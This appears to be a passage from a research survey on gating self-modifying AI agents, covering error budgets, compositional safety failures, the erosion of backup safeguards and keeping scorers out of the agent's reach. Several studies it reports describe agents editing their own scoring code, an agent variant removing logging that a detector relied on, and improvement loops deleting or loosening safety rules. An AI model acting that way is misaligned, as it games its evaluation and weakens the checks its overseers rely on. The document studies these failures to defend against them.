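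The budget did reduce errors in a second group of simulations, where each run had 40 proposals, some helpful, some harmful and some with no effect. With a flat 5% level, 3.4–4.0% of runs had a false promotion, compared with 0.15–0.20% under the budget. Almost all of the difference came from the changes with no effect. Even without the budget, at most one run in 2,000 promoted a harmful change.

But the budget also blocked real improvements. When the best available changes were large, runs with the budget promoted an average of 5.03 improvements, compared with 5.36 without it, and used 20% more evidence. When the best available changes were small, runs with the budget promoted 0.32 instead of 1.30, and the final gain was about a quarter as large. In these simulations, an operator who mainly fears harmful changes would have been better off without the budget.

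The image-classifier run promoted one change and rejected the next, but both decisions were easy, so the run doesn't show whether an error budget makes a difference. The first candidate passed its 2.5% test by a very wide margin. The second had more losses than wins, so it would have failed at a flat 5% level as well as at the 0.83% that the budget allowed. A budget matters more when a run makes hundreds of decisions and a single false promotion would do serious harm, but Wu and colleagues did not test a real learning system under those conditions.

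### When shrinking levels block useful changes

As the significance level shrinks, a test limited to a fixed number of comparisons misses more real improvements. Wu and colleagues calculated this effect for a candidate that wins 55% of its paired comparisons, with no ties and at most 512 comparisons per test. They also calculated the highest chance of promotion that any valid test could achieve with the same amount of evidence.

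| Test | Chance of promotion with their betting test | Highest chance possible |
|---|---|---|
| Any test at a flat 5% level | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1st test under the budget | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 10th test under the budget | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th test under the budget | 1.0% | 4.0% |

A better test would help, but by the tenth decision no test of this size would promote the candidate more than about one time in seven.

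If every test is limited to the same maximum of *N* comparisons, promotions eventually stop. When each comparison is a win or a loss, any set of results is at most 2^N times as likely under a real improvement as under no effect. A test that promotes a useless candidate with probability α therefore promotes a good one with probability at most 2^N × α. Because the values of α across all tests add up to no more than δ, the expected number of promotions over an endless run is at most 2^N × δ. This bound is finite, so promotions must stop, but for tests of 512 comparisons it is too large to be useful for estimating when.

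Promotions can continue if later tests are allowed to be larger. The evidence required rises with the logarithm of the test number, so the hundredth test needs only about 60% more evidence than the tenth to detect an improvement of the same size. A bigger problem is that improvements may get smaller as a system matures. Under Wu and colleagues' formula for a simple fixed-size test, halving the true gain quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Renewing the error budget every month would also let promotions continue, but the guarantee would then apply to each month separately and not to the whole life of the system.

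### Limiting the share of bad promotions

Another approach accepts some bad promotions as long as they are a small share of the total. TRUST, a gate that Gao and colleagues designed for agents that edit their own harness, limits what they call the false evolution rate. This is the expected share of promotions that reduce true performance by at least a chosen loss tolerance.

TRUST starts with a budget *q* and deducts α/(R + 1) from it for every test at level α, where *R* is the number of promotions so far. If the tested candidate is promoted, the run will end with at least R + 1 promotions, so a bad candidate can make up at most 1/(R + 1) of them. The deduction covers the most the test can add to the expected share of bad promotions, and the gate never lets the total deductions exceed *q*.

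In the experiments, *q* was 30% and each run had 30 rounds, so an equal division would charge one percentage point per round. Before any promotion, that charge allows a test at the 1% level, which requires evidence of 100. After four promotions, it allows a test at the 5% level, which requires evidence of only 20. TRUST therefore becomes more lenient as promotions accumulate, whereas the budget of Wu and colleagues makes each test stricter than the last. Before each test, a language model also looks at the candidate and assigns it a larger or smaller part of the budget. A poor judgment may waste some of the budget but cannot break the guarantee, because the charges still have to fit within *q*.

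Gao and colleagues compared gates on HotpotQA (questions that require several Wikipedia articles), DROP (reading questions that involve calculation) and APPS (programming problems). They ran each gate five times per setting. A gate could test a candidate on up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200, and they measured performance on 300 other tasks. In the table, a non-improving promotion is one that did not raise the score on those 300 tasks, a stricter definition than the one in the guarantee.

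| Tasks and model | Gain: greedy | Gain: PACE | Gain: TRUST | Non-improving promotions: greedy | Non-improving promotions: TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 7.9 | 10.2 | 11.6 | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 20.7 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 44.7% | 0% |
| DROP, DeepSeek | 36.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 35.3% | 0% |
| DROP, Qwen | 15.2 | 13.2 | 17.2 | 37.4% | 0% |
| APPS, DeepSeek | 33.9 | 28.7 | 34.6 | 41.1% | 0% |
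| APPS, Qwen | 28.0 | 26.2 | 26.5 | 50.4% | 6.7% |

On average, 45.59% of the greedy gate's promotions were non-improving, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. Their average gains were much closer, at 24.8 points for TRUST and 23.6 for the greedy gate, and the greedy gate gained more in two settings, DROP with DeepSeek and APPS with Qwen. PACE, the betting gate from the previous section, had a lower non-improving share than either, at 1.1%, but a smaller average gain, at 22.4 points.

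Some of the greedy gate's mistakes made the agent substantially worse. In one APPS run, it promoted an instruction that let the agent finish once its program seemed to pass the first example in the problem statement. On the gate's 40 test tasks, four scores rose and two fell, which raised the average from 60.5% to 64.5%. On the 300 held-out problems, however, the average share of test cases passed fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. One of those problems was about days off in a Martian year. Its first example contained only whole weeks, and the agent's new program ignored leftover days.

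The comparison favors gates that make a few large promotions, because Gao and colleagues planted weaknesses in the starting harness. On HotpotQA, for instance, the agent began with instructions to answer with the first article title it saw. Gao and colleagues also tested two versions of the budget from Wu and colleagues, which together promoted only three changes across all runs. But both versions used formulas that require very large leads on small samples. With 40 tasks, one requires a lead of about 32 points in the first test and 47 in the tenth. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the same budget would perform with an exact paired test or a betting test.

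### How much TRUST's guarantee promises

With the published settings, TRUST guarantees that, on average, no more than 30% of promotions will lower performance by 10 points or more. Few operators would be satisfied with that. TRUST did far better in experiments, so the case for using it rests more on those results than on the theorem.

The results also depend on the loss tolerance, which Gao and colleagues varied on HotpotQA with DeepSeek. With no tolerance, TRUST promoted nothing. With a tolerance of 15 points, 57.7% of its promotions were non-improving, and the gain was the same as with 10 points.

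This is partly because TRUST, when testing whether a candidate is 15 points worse, counts a tie as evidence that it is not, so the evidence grows even when both versions get the same score. At that tolerance, 40 ties in a row bring the evidence to between 23 and 45, depending on how many of the tasks earlier rounds have used. If the budget is divided equally, the threshold falls to 20 after four promotions, so an edit that changes nothing would pass. With a 10-point tolerance, 40 ties bring the evidence only to between 5 and 9.

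TRUST also corrects for reused tasks by raising their threshold by a fixed amount, equivalent to 2 points of performance in the main experiments. The guarantee holds only if reuse never makes an unacceptable candidate look better than the tolerance limit by more than this amount. Gao and colleagues did not estimate the amount from data, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Hu and Tang found average inflation of 7.2 points with 64 reused tasks and 1.7 points with 256, so 2 points is plausible for a pool of 200. However, they studied other systems, and an average does not show that inflation always stays within 2 points. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek, removing the correction raised the non-improving share from 10% to 23%. Tripling the correction reduced the share to zero but also reduced the gain from 11.6 points to 7.1.

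### Small losses that add up

A loss tolerance also lets small losses accumulate when the gate compares each candidate only with the incumbent, as TRUST does. Suppose an agent solves 80% of its tasks, and the gate accepts any candidate less than 1 percentage point worse than the incumbent. After 30 promotions that each lower the score by just under a point, the agent solves only about 50%, even though every promotion met the gate's rule. Gains from other promotions may not offset these losses. For example, if the proposer keeps looking for shorter and cheaper prompts, most of its changes may reduce accuracy slightly.

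Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this kind of deterioration, under the name "bio-creep", in a 2021 *Biometrics* paper on medical prediction models that change after approval. According to Wu and colleagues, Feng's team considered rules that compare a new model with previously approved ones, and recognized that a gate becomes less able to approve good changes as its error budget is used up.

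The remedy is to compare every candidate with both the incumbent and a fixed reference version. If the reference is the original agent at 80%, a candidate at 78.5% fails however close it is to the incumbent. Total losses then stay within 1 point, apart from testing errors. However, if the agent has since improved to 90%, the old reference would still allow it to slip back to just above 79%. The operator should update the reference, but only to a version that has proved strictly better. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring every promotion to be an improvement, which also rules out cheaper versions that are equally accurate.

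Enforcing a small tolerance also takes many tasks. Suppose a candidate is as good as the current version, and the two get different results on a fifth of the tasks. To pass the candidate 80% of the time at the 5% level, a standard test needs about 12,000 tasks with a 1-point tolerance but only about 120 with a 10-point tolerance. In practice, a gate limited to 40 tasks per decision must either tolerate large losses or reject most changes.

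### When changes affect the tests themselves

All of these guarantees assume that promoting a change does not alter the source of the test tasks. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that a self-modifying agent may generate its own training data, build its own components and influence how it is evaluated. Each promotion can then change the conditions of the next test. The guarantee no longer holds in that case, although the gate may still work. In some settings, a system that keeps retraining on data it has influenced still stabilizes if each update changes the data only slightly.

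Sengupta's system, SEA, keeps the underlying model frozen and records a certificate in every round with the decision and the amount of error budget used. Its gate for harness edits builds on the budget of Wu and colleagues and adds a correction for shifts that the agent causes and a check for changes over time. It is still an open conjecture that the guarantee holds in such a loop. The experiments don't test this conjecture because Sengupta left the gate out of the live runs to save time. In those runs, SEA's other mechanisms raised the number of software problems solved from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, in a single run each.

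Even with fresh, independent test data, a system can become too flexible to learn reliably from the training data it has. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies systems that change the range of rules they can learn. Its example is a classifier that uses a polynomial to separate two classes and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its score. A polynomial of degree 99 can match any labels on 100 different points along a line, even random labels, so a perfect fit to 100 training examples no longer suggests that the classifier will work on new examples.

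Their main theorem states that guarantees that hold for any data distribution still hold after self-modification if and only if the capacity of everything the system could turn itself into has a fixed limit. Capacity measures how flexibly a set of rules can fit arbitrary labels. They therefore propose promoting a candidate only if it beats the incumbent by a set margin on independent validation data and stays under a capacity limit that depends on the amount of training data. This limit is easy to state for polynomials, as a maximum degree, but harder to apply to an agent that edits English instructions and code, because there is no agreed way to measure the capacity of a prompt.

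## Harm that a gate's tests do not show

An agent that has deleted the wrong file might write itself a rule to check the path before every destructive action. Like the overbroad lessons described earlier, the rule could prevent the next mistake but make the agent worse at jobs it used to finish.

### Damage to what already worked

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a gate that tests for such side effects. When an agent's scores stall or drop and a closer check confirms a failure, software outside the agent stores the session. The agent then writes a rule to prevent the failure. To test the rule, the gate replays up to three stored failures of the same kind and up to two protected cases, which are stored sessions where some part of the agent's work scored well. Automatic judges score each replay from 0 to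 1 on several measures, such as task completion and correct use of tools. The gate promotes the rule only if it

- raises the measure it was meant to improve by at least 0.05 in at least one of the failed sessions, and
- lowers no measure by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

A single drop of that size leads to rejection, however large the gain.

Tayebati and colleagues ran the system 16 times, with four models and three benchmarks. The gate decided on 803 rules by replay, promoting 420 and rejecting 383. Of the rejected rules, 172 had not helped with the failure that prompted them. The other 211 had helped but made something else worse, in one case lowering task completion by 0.60. So about a third of the 631 rules that helped with the failure that prompted them did measurable damage elsewhere.

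The figure of 211 could be too high, because the gate compares a new run of each session with the stored one, and these agents behave partly at random. With up to five sessions and at least four measures for each, even a harmless rule has about 20 chances to fall 0.05 behind by luck. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often repeated replays would give the same verdict. The figure could also be too low, because two protected cases are very few and the gate doesn't choose them for their relevance to the new rule. The system also stores a session only when something in it went wrong, so a task that the agent has always done well never becomes a protected case.

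On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the gate could not replay sessions because it would have had to rebuild the task's environment each time. Instead, it counted failures in the next three sessions and promoted a rule if failures had become less frequent. This test had no protected cases, and when there was no earlier record to compare with, one session without the failure was enough to promote the rule. The gate rejected no rules in the four Terminal-Bench runs.

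Rules that pass one at a time can still hurt the agent as they accumulate. On AppWorld, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.017 higher than the same agent without self-written rules over the first quarter of the tasks, but 0.016 lower over the last quarter. Meanwhile, its active rules grew from 13 to 70, and the text it processed per turn grew from 1.5 to 2.5 times the other agent's. The rules may have contradicted one another, or there may have been too many of them. A second check, which replays every stored session with all active rules, missed the decline because it reports only drops of 0.05 or more in a single session, and this loss was smaller and spread across many tasks.

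This was the only clear decline among the five configurations with such data, and chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 10% of the time. Overall, the agent completed more of its work with self-written rules than without them in all 16 comparisons, although only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues did not test a version that promotes every rule immediately, so the experiments don't show how much of the benefit came from the gate.

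### Changes that do harm only together

Accumulated rules caused a sharper drop in an experiment reported in *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026). The system's gate rejects any edit that makes the agent fail a task it had already solved. In simulated customer service for a telecom company, the system added a reminder to the agent's instructions in each of five consecutive rounds, and all five passed the gate. The agent's compliance score rose from 89.5% to 100% and then slipped to 94.7%. A sixth reminder also passed, and the score fell 14 points to 80.7%. The language model that reviews edits before the gate had flagged that all five earlier edits were of the same type, but it approved the sixth because most of the earlier edits had produced their predicted effects.

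The Darwin Agent Team attributes the drop to conflicts among the reminders. Measuring how much of the damage came from the combination would require testing the sixth reminder without the other five. Within two rounds, the system replaced the reminders with a different kind of edit and recovered.

The gate missed the earlier slippage because it counted a task as solved if either of the agent's two attempts succeeded. A task the agent completes in 95% of attempts therefore counts as solved in 99.75% of tests. If conflicting reminders lower that success rate to 70%, the task still counts as solved in 91% of tests.

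The same gate allowed a longer decline on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. With GPT-5.4 as the agent's model, accuracy peaked at 73.8% and ended at 49.5% after 15 rounds. To prevent this, the Darwin Agent Team kept several versions of the harness and sent each task to the version with the best record on similar tasks. An edit then had to pass only on the tasks its version handled. Accuracy rose to 87.4% and did not decline. But *HarnessX* reports no results on held-out tasks. The method also chooses a version for each task using past results on the same tasks, so its advantage could be smaller on new tasks.

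Some changes are safe separately but unsafe together. Suppose an agent's instructions let a group of people access the bank accounts listed in its memory. One edit adds Bob to the group, which is harmless if the list is empty. Another edit adds a company account to the list, which is harmless if Bob is not in the group. With both edits in place, Bob can access the company account.

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example and reports a search for such failures in practice. This is a different team from those behind the airline agent and Self-Harness. They used existing methods to generate changes to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, with no attacker involved. For each pair of changes, they ran the agent on the same request with neither change, with each change alone, and with both. A pair qualified if the agent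 was safe in the first three versions and still did its job with either change alone. The last two columns of the table count the failures that remained when the researchers added a safety check.

| Benchmark | Qualifying pairs | Unsafe together | Left after retesting the whole harness | Left with a monitor during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
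| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 5 | 1 |

The share of unsafe pairs ranges from 1.5% to 18%, but the study was not designed to estimate how common these failures are in ordinary use. Testing every pair would not be enough to prevent them, because the researchers also found 18 groups of three changes that were unsafe together even though each change and each pair was safe.

The number of combinations grows quickly as items are added. If memory, instructions and tools each contain 10 stored items, there are 300 pairs and 1,000 triples of items from different components. One new item adds 120 combinations, and each would need its own tests.

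Retesting the whole harness after every change avoids testing each combination of changes separately. The airline gate does this when it tests its accepted edits together. However, such a test reveals an interaction only if one of its tasks exercises the changes involved. In the table, a method based on whole-harness tests missed 12 of the 43 failures.

The monitor that Zhang and colleagues propose works after promotion. It keeps a map of groups of stored items that might interact. When all the items in a group are in use, it checks the agent's next action before the action takes effect. It missed 3 of the 43 failures and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. It can't catch a combination that is missing from its map.

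### Losing backup safeguards

When two safeguards block the same harm, deleting one of them may not change any test result. So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, studied this problem with an agent that logs in to apps using stored notes. In some tasks, the note for an app contains another user's working password, which the agent does not need and must not use. The harness has four written safeguards:

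- Each note names the user it belongs to.
- The agent may use a password from a note only if it matches the requester's own.
- After logging in, the agent checks whose account it is in.
- The agent must never act on another person's account.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent's model, either of the first two safeguards alone keeps password misuse at or below 5% of runs on these trap tasks. That is the study's threshold for counting a harness as protected.

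Safeguard depth is the smallest number of safeguards whose removal would let harm through. To measure it, So and colleagues ran the agent with every possible combination of the four safeguards. The full set has a depth of 2. Deleting any one safeguard leaves the harness protected, but deleting the first two raises misuse to 5.8%, just over the limit. Deleting all four raises it to 69%. If only one of the first two is missing, misuse stays below 1%, but the depth falls to 1.

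So and colleagues call a deletion masked if the harness is protected both before and after it. Masked deletions caused new misuse in 1.6% of trap tasks, compared with 42% for deletions that left the harness unprotected. A typical test batch had 40 tasks, about four of them with a trap, so it would reveal new misuse from a masked deletion only about 6% of the time.

So and colleagues then ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 loops, a program proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard per round, usually for eight rounds. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely. Some loops used the password tasks, and others used a simulated operations service where the agent deletes old entries. In that service's trap tasks, the agent sees a note with a suggested command that would also delete an entry still in use. The service's safeguards include asking the owner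 before deleting anything, which uses up some of the agent's limited steps.

| Tasks (DeepSeek as the agent's model) | Success lost by keeping all safeguards | Loops that became unprotected: greedy gate | Loops that became unprotected: exact paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | 12 points | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Clean-up, four steps allowed | none | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Clean-up, three steps allowed | 70 points | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

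In the password tasks, no single deletion had a clear effect on success, so most of the greedy gate's promotions were due to chance. It accepted 48% of the proposed deletions, while the paired test accepted 4%. In the clean-up tasks, however, the agent had only three steps, and the safeguards left it too few to finish. Deleting them produced a real gain in the score, and the paired test often accepted the deletion. The test detected that gain correctly, but the score did not measure the lost protection.

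### Why a larger test can remove more safeguards

Next, So and colleagues varied how much one safeguard lowered the agent's success. They allowed four steps, enough to follow every rule, but made some owners never reply when the agent asked for permission. When this lowered the agent's success by 15 points, paired gates that used 40 tasks per batch lost protection in all six loops, while gates that used 20 tasks kept it in all six.

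A gate that tests a larger batch of tasks can detect smaller real gains, including gains from deleting a safeguard. If the rule about asking the owner lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points, removing it yields about 3 extra successes in 20 tasks and about 6 in 40. With no losses, the exact paired test needs 5 wins to reach significance at the 5% level, so 40 tasks usually provide enough evidence of a gain and 20 usually do not.

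Small batches are not a good remedy, because they miss useful improvements for the same reason, and they may not protect reliably either. None of the six 20-task loops lost protection, but a simulation that So and colleagues had fixed in advance predicted that about two would, so the result may be partly luck. With 120 tasks, five of six loops lost protection when it lowered the score by only 3 points. But those batches included many tasks more than once, and counting each task once would have reversed three of the gate's five acceptances. The result is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the exact drop in score at which protection fails.

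### Reusing the harness with another model

Lost depth may do no harm until something else changes, such as an operator moving a harness to a cheaper model without retesting it. So and colleagues ran the final harnesses from the password loops under Qwen3-30B, a weaker model. Among the harnesses that were still protected under DeepSeek, those from a paired gate misused passwords in 0.4% of runs, compared with 30% for those from the other gates.

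Different safeguards mattered for the weaker model, Qwen3-30B. With DeepSeek, checking a noted password against the requester's own prevented nearly all misuse. With Qwen3-30B, a harness with only that check misused passwords in 57.5% of runs, barely less than the 60% with no safeguards. The name on each note mattered much more, and harnesses that kept the names and at least one other safeguard had 2 cases of misuse in 200 runs.

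Qwen3-30B solves only about 5% of the ordinary tasks, so few operators would choose it for this job. With GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, which can solve them, the two groups of harnesses differed by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. Safeguard depth is also a rough guide to what will happen after a switch, because it counts safeguards without showing which ones the new model will follow.

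The wider evidence is limited too. The two environments that So and colleagues studied each had one type of harm and four written safeguards. Because the researchers planted most of the deletions, the experiments show how gates respond to proposed deletions, not how often real systems propose them. Strong models also avoided several other harms without any written rule. In a retail test, DeepSeek asked for confirmation before all 136 changes to customer records even after the researchers deleted the instruction to do so.

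### Keeping the backups

Testing for harm more thoroughly helps, but it does not preserve depth. One gate in the study ran up to 120 trap tests on each version that would otherwise pass and rejected any that showed new misuse. None of its six password loops became unprotected, but five ended with a depth of 1. Under Qwen3-30B, the final harnesses misused passwords in 21% of runs. The extra tests ran each version with its remaining safeguards working, so they could not show what would happen if one failed.

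A remedy that takes fewer resources is to freeze the safety text by having the gate restore the old wording before it tests a candidate. So and colleagues tried this in four loops where a model could freely rewrite the rest of the harness. The final agents solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks, up from 40% at the start and more than under any other gate with free rewriting. With Qwen3-30B, they misused passwords in 1.9% of runs. In the three-step clean-up tasks, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six loops protected, and the success rate was 5 points lower than under the greedy gate. However, the operator has to know which rule to freeze, and the gate still deleted other safeguards around it.

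Text outside the frozen part can also weaken a safeguard. One of the four agents gained a tip that discouraged "extra profile/account checks". A related problem appeared when So and colleagues ran GEPA, an existing prompt optimizer, without freezing anything. All three final harnesses kept the password rules word for word, but in two of them GEPA had turned the notes into instructions to log in with the stored passwords. DeepSeek still followed the rules. With Qwen3-30B, those two harnesses misused passwords in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, while the original harness did so in none of 80. This is an example of the risk, but there are too few cases to estimate its size.

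Another remedy is to test the candidate with each safeguard removed in turn, and promote it only if it beats the incumbent and every reduced version stays protected. A candidate with four safeguards needs 120 extra runs, at 30 trap tasks per reduced version. In the password tasks, this kept all six loops protected without reducing success compared with the greedy gate. Misuse with Qwen3-30B was 4%, compared with 21% for the harm tests, which used a similar amount of compute. In the three-step clean-up tasks, the gate also protected every loop, but it kept three safeguards to do so, and success was 35 points lower than under the greedy gate. An operator would accept that loss only if the harm were serious and the remaining safeguards could plausibly fail.

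Thirty trap tasks are also too few for a precise check. A reduced version that misuses passwords in 10% of runs, twice the limit, still passes 18% of the time. Because of such errors, four of the six password loops ended with a depth of 1. Even a perfect check of this kind confirms only that the depth is at least 2. Confirming a depth of 3 would require testing the system with each pair of safeguards removed, which takes 6 tests for four safeguards and 45 for ten.

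A test that removes whole safeguards also does not detect when a change has weakened the wording of one. When a language model could rewrite the harness freely, it rarely deleted a rule and more often relaxed it. One rewrite told the agent to check whose account it was in only if the note's owner was uncertain or clearly someone else. When this rule was the only safeguard, misuse occurred in 38% of trap runs with the original wording and 63% with the rewritten wording. In all three loops that combined free rewriting with the removal test, the gate accepted a weaker version of the rule about matching passwords.

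## Keeping the gate outside the system's control

An agent can pass the gate without getting better at anything if it can edit its scoring program, read the test answers, lower the threshold for promotion or delete failed attempts from the record. Statistical tests don't help, because falsely high scores on every task look like overwhelming evidence of improvement.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents change a scorer that sits among the files they may edit. The agents had to improve programs that predict credit risk, classify images and judge the sentiment of sentences. Nobody told them to tamper with anything, but they changed the scoring code in about half of the runs. Computing the score from a clean copy outside the agent's workspace stopped these edits from affecting it, but the median run took 25–31% longer. The agents used small open models. The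 runs were split evenly between two agent designs, so the overall rate could mean that one design nearly always edited the scorer and the other almost never did.

The scorer, the test data and the record all need protection. In the same study, a scripted attack that trained on the test data succeeded every time when only the scorer was locked, and an attack on the scorer succeeded every time when only the test data was off limits. In experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one variant of the agent removed logging that a detector relied on.

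### What the system must not be able to change

A self-modifying system should have no write access to

- the test tasks, their answers and the programs that score them,
- the promotion rule, including its thresholds and the count of error budget already used,
- the record of proposals, tests and decisions, and the software that writes it,
- its own permissions, passwords and spending limits, and
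- the software that installs, restores or stops a version, along with the saved copies of earlier versions.

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* recommends keeping the scoring scripts, tests and logs in read-only storage outside the isolated environment where the agent runs. The agent also must not be able to read hidden tests. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own harness in an environment that never contains the scorers, the private test tasks or any credentials. A separate process scores each solution without relying on the agent's account of what it ran.

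The definition of success needs the same protection. In *L3M* (2026), agents can work on software whose properties have formal proofs. An agent could make a proof easier by weakening the theorem or adding an assumption, and the software would pass its checks without being any better. *L3M* therefore calls for someone other than the optimizing agent to control the specification.

Isolation doesn't stop a proposer from exploiting a flaw that it can predict. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a worst-case version of this limit. If a proposer can predict the decisions of a gate that always gives an answer, it can construct a change that is bad if the gate accepts it and good if the gate rejects it, so no such gate can be right about every candidate. A gate with a limited test can still give guarantees, but only about what that test measures. In *Infinity Machine*, two scoring programs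 written by the operator had exploitable flaws for a full round before anyone fixed them. The system also holds unusually large gains for review, which is sensible because an exploit often looks like a breakthrough.

### Changing the gate itself

Gates sometimes need repair, but a system shouldn't be able to repair its own gate through the ordinary promotion process. A new gate that judged the change would be approving itself, and the old gate couldn't properly judge it by task scores, which don't measure how well a gate catches bad changes. Gong and colleagues therefore want the decision to stay with an authority that the proposed change cannot modify or replace. They add that a different verifier isn't necessarily independent. For example, two checkers built on the same model may miss the same errors.

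Part of the evaluation can still adapt. In *Verify by Doing* (2026), the evaluator revises its working checklists while the agent revises its harness, but the permissions, the method of choosing between candidates and the acceptance rules stay fixed. In *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), coding agents write the candidates, but a separate component controls what each agent works from and whether the search continues. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) explains that without a fixed external evaluator, a system that changes its own criteria has no stable standard for measuring progress.

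*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement Under Human Governance* (August 2026) reports a seven-round experiment in which a candidate failed in the third round and the system paused. An investigation found that an integrity rule required files to stay identical, even though some of them change in normal operation. After a separate review, the experimenter corrected the rule for later rounds and left the third round on record as a failure. Applying the corrected rule retroactively would have made it possible to rescue a rejected candidate by loosening the test.

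### Automatic approval for stricter rules

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes Antahkarana, a runtime (software that runs agents and carries out their actions) that may tighten its own rules but cannot loosen them without a person. Soni writes the acceptance tests for each feature before the feature itself, and every later change must also pass the earlier tests. The system therefore plays no part in setting the standard that its changes must meet.

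In the first form of self-improvement that Soni built, the system can propose changes only to policy rules, such as a risk threshold or a category of blocked actions. A proposal cannot express a change to the tests or the verifier because the proposal format has no terms for them. A separate procedure determines whether a proposal would make a rule stricter or looser, regardless of how the proposer describes it. Stricter rules take effect automatically once they pass the tests, while looser ones always need human approval. The procedure also compares each proposal's predicted effect on recorded cases with the measured effect, and closes the proposal if the prediction was wrong. In a demonstration, the system responded to near misses by lowering its notification threshold from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59, which needed no approval because it made the rule stricter.

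This arrangement works well when the main danger is a rule that allows too much. But a stricter rule can block work that users need, as the safeguards did in the clean-up tasks described earlier. Strict rules may accumulate because adding one is automatic, while removing one has to wait for a person. A lower notification threshold also sends people more notices, so they may read each one less carefully.

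The most important safety property is that no action happens without permission. A control component has to issue a single-use token for each specific action, and the software that carries out actions accepts nothing else. Soni used a program to check all 291 reachable states of a simplified model of the token system. The program found no state in which an action went ahead without a valid token, a token worked twice, or a stopped agent acted later.

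A faulty checker might also find no problems, so Soni made three deliberately broken models, each allowing one of those violations. The checker caught all three, and the shortest examples of the violations were 4, 8 and 5 steps long. If a later change to the checker lets a broken model through, the test suite fails.

Over six more releases, the runtime gained features such as long-term memory, agents that use tools and a way to improve its own capabilities. The test suite grew from 122 tests to 563, all of which passed, and the original safety properties held without modification. However, Soni, the paper's only author, built the system, wrote the test suite and ran the tests. Soni acknowledges that the results are self-graded and proposes having outsiders attack the system as a remedy, but no such attacks had been completed when the paper appeared.

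Checking all 291 states also doesn't verify all the code. The model leaves out the learned component that scores risk. If that component rates a dangerous action as safe, the system can issue a valid token for it without violating the proven property. The real software may differ from the model too. Soni replays execution traces through the model and monitors a sample of live events, which reduces this gap but doesn't eliminate it.

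The gate for capability changes has the same limits. Soni checked the gate's decision rules over 72 possible inputs and confirmed, for example, that it never promotes a candidate that only ties with the incumbent. This check doesn't establish that a measured gain is real. In one run with a small model, accuracy on held-out tasks rose from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected a candidate that had only become more confident.

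### Who approves a promotion

In some designs, a person approves every promotion. *EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for foreign-trade businesses that reviews finished conversations and proposes new or revised skills. The server stores each proposal and shows the user every file the proposal would write. If the user confirms, the server installs the stored copy, so the text cannot change between review and installation. The server refuses an update if the skill has changed since the proposal, and it keeps one earlier version of the skill so that the user can undo the change. Version 1.0, an earlier release, enforced confirmation only in the user interface, which would not stop a request that reached the server by another route.

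EvoAgent's users see what a skill contains, but the confirmation process doesn't test whether the skill helps. The team's 55 software tests cover this process, but the team did not evaluate how it affects performance.

In the August 2026 experiment, candidates were tested first, and a recommendation to promote one had no effect until the experimenter authorized it. Each round allowed at most one change to the system's validators and other supporting software. Before building a candidate, the system had to record the expected effects and the conditions for failure. Four candidates passed and were approved, one failed, and nothing qualified for a change in the last two rounds. Because the experimenter approved every candidate that passed, the results don't show whether human approval caught anything that the automatic checks missed. The same person designed the rules, ran the experiment and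 made every promotion decision, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes an agent that edits its own core code, with a panel of language models deciding on each edit. Software compares a digital fingerprint of each edit before and after review to make sure that nothing changed in between. The owner chooses how much the agent may change, sets a spending limit and can stop the system through a supervisor program outside the agent, but doesn't approve each edit. One deployment made 1,085 changes to its own code in 161 days, or almost seven a day, which an owner would struggle to study closely.

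The panel recently blocked 63.5% of attempted edits, but that doesn't mean it blocked the right ones. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots. The review code is also in the repository that the agent edits. In the most permissive mode, the agent can change protected files if the panel approves, so the current reviewers could approve a weaker review process. This falls short of the separation that Gong and colleagues recommend, although the spending limit and the stop command remain outside the agent's control.

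### What a reviewer can judge

Someone reading a proposed change can often tell whether it expands the system's access, weakens a safeguard or conflicts with the system's purpose, but reading is a poor way to predict performance. In the telecom experiment, for example, the sixth reminder resembled the five before it, yet compliance fell sharply. Reviewers therefore need both test results and a clear account of what the change will do.

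Approval prompts often leave out the second part. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and files, and 31 involved approval prompts that didn't give users enough information. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script shows a short command but none of the code the script will run.

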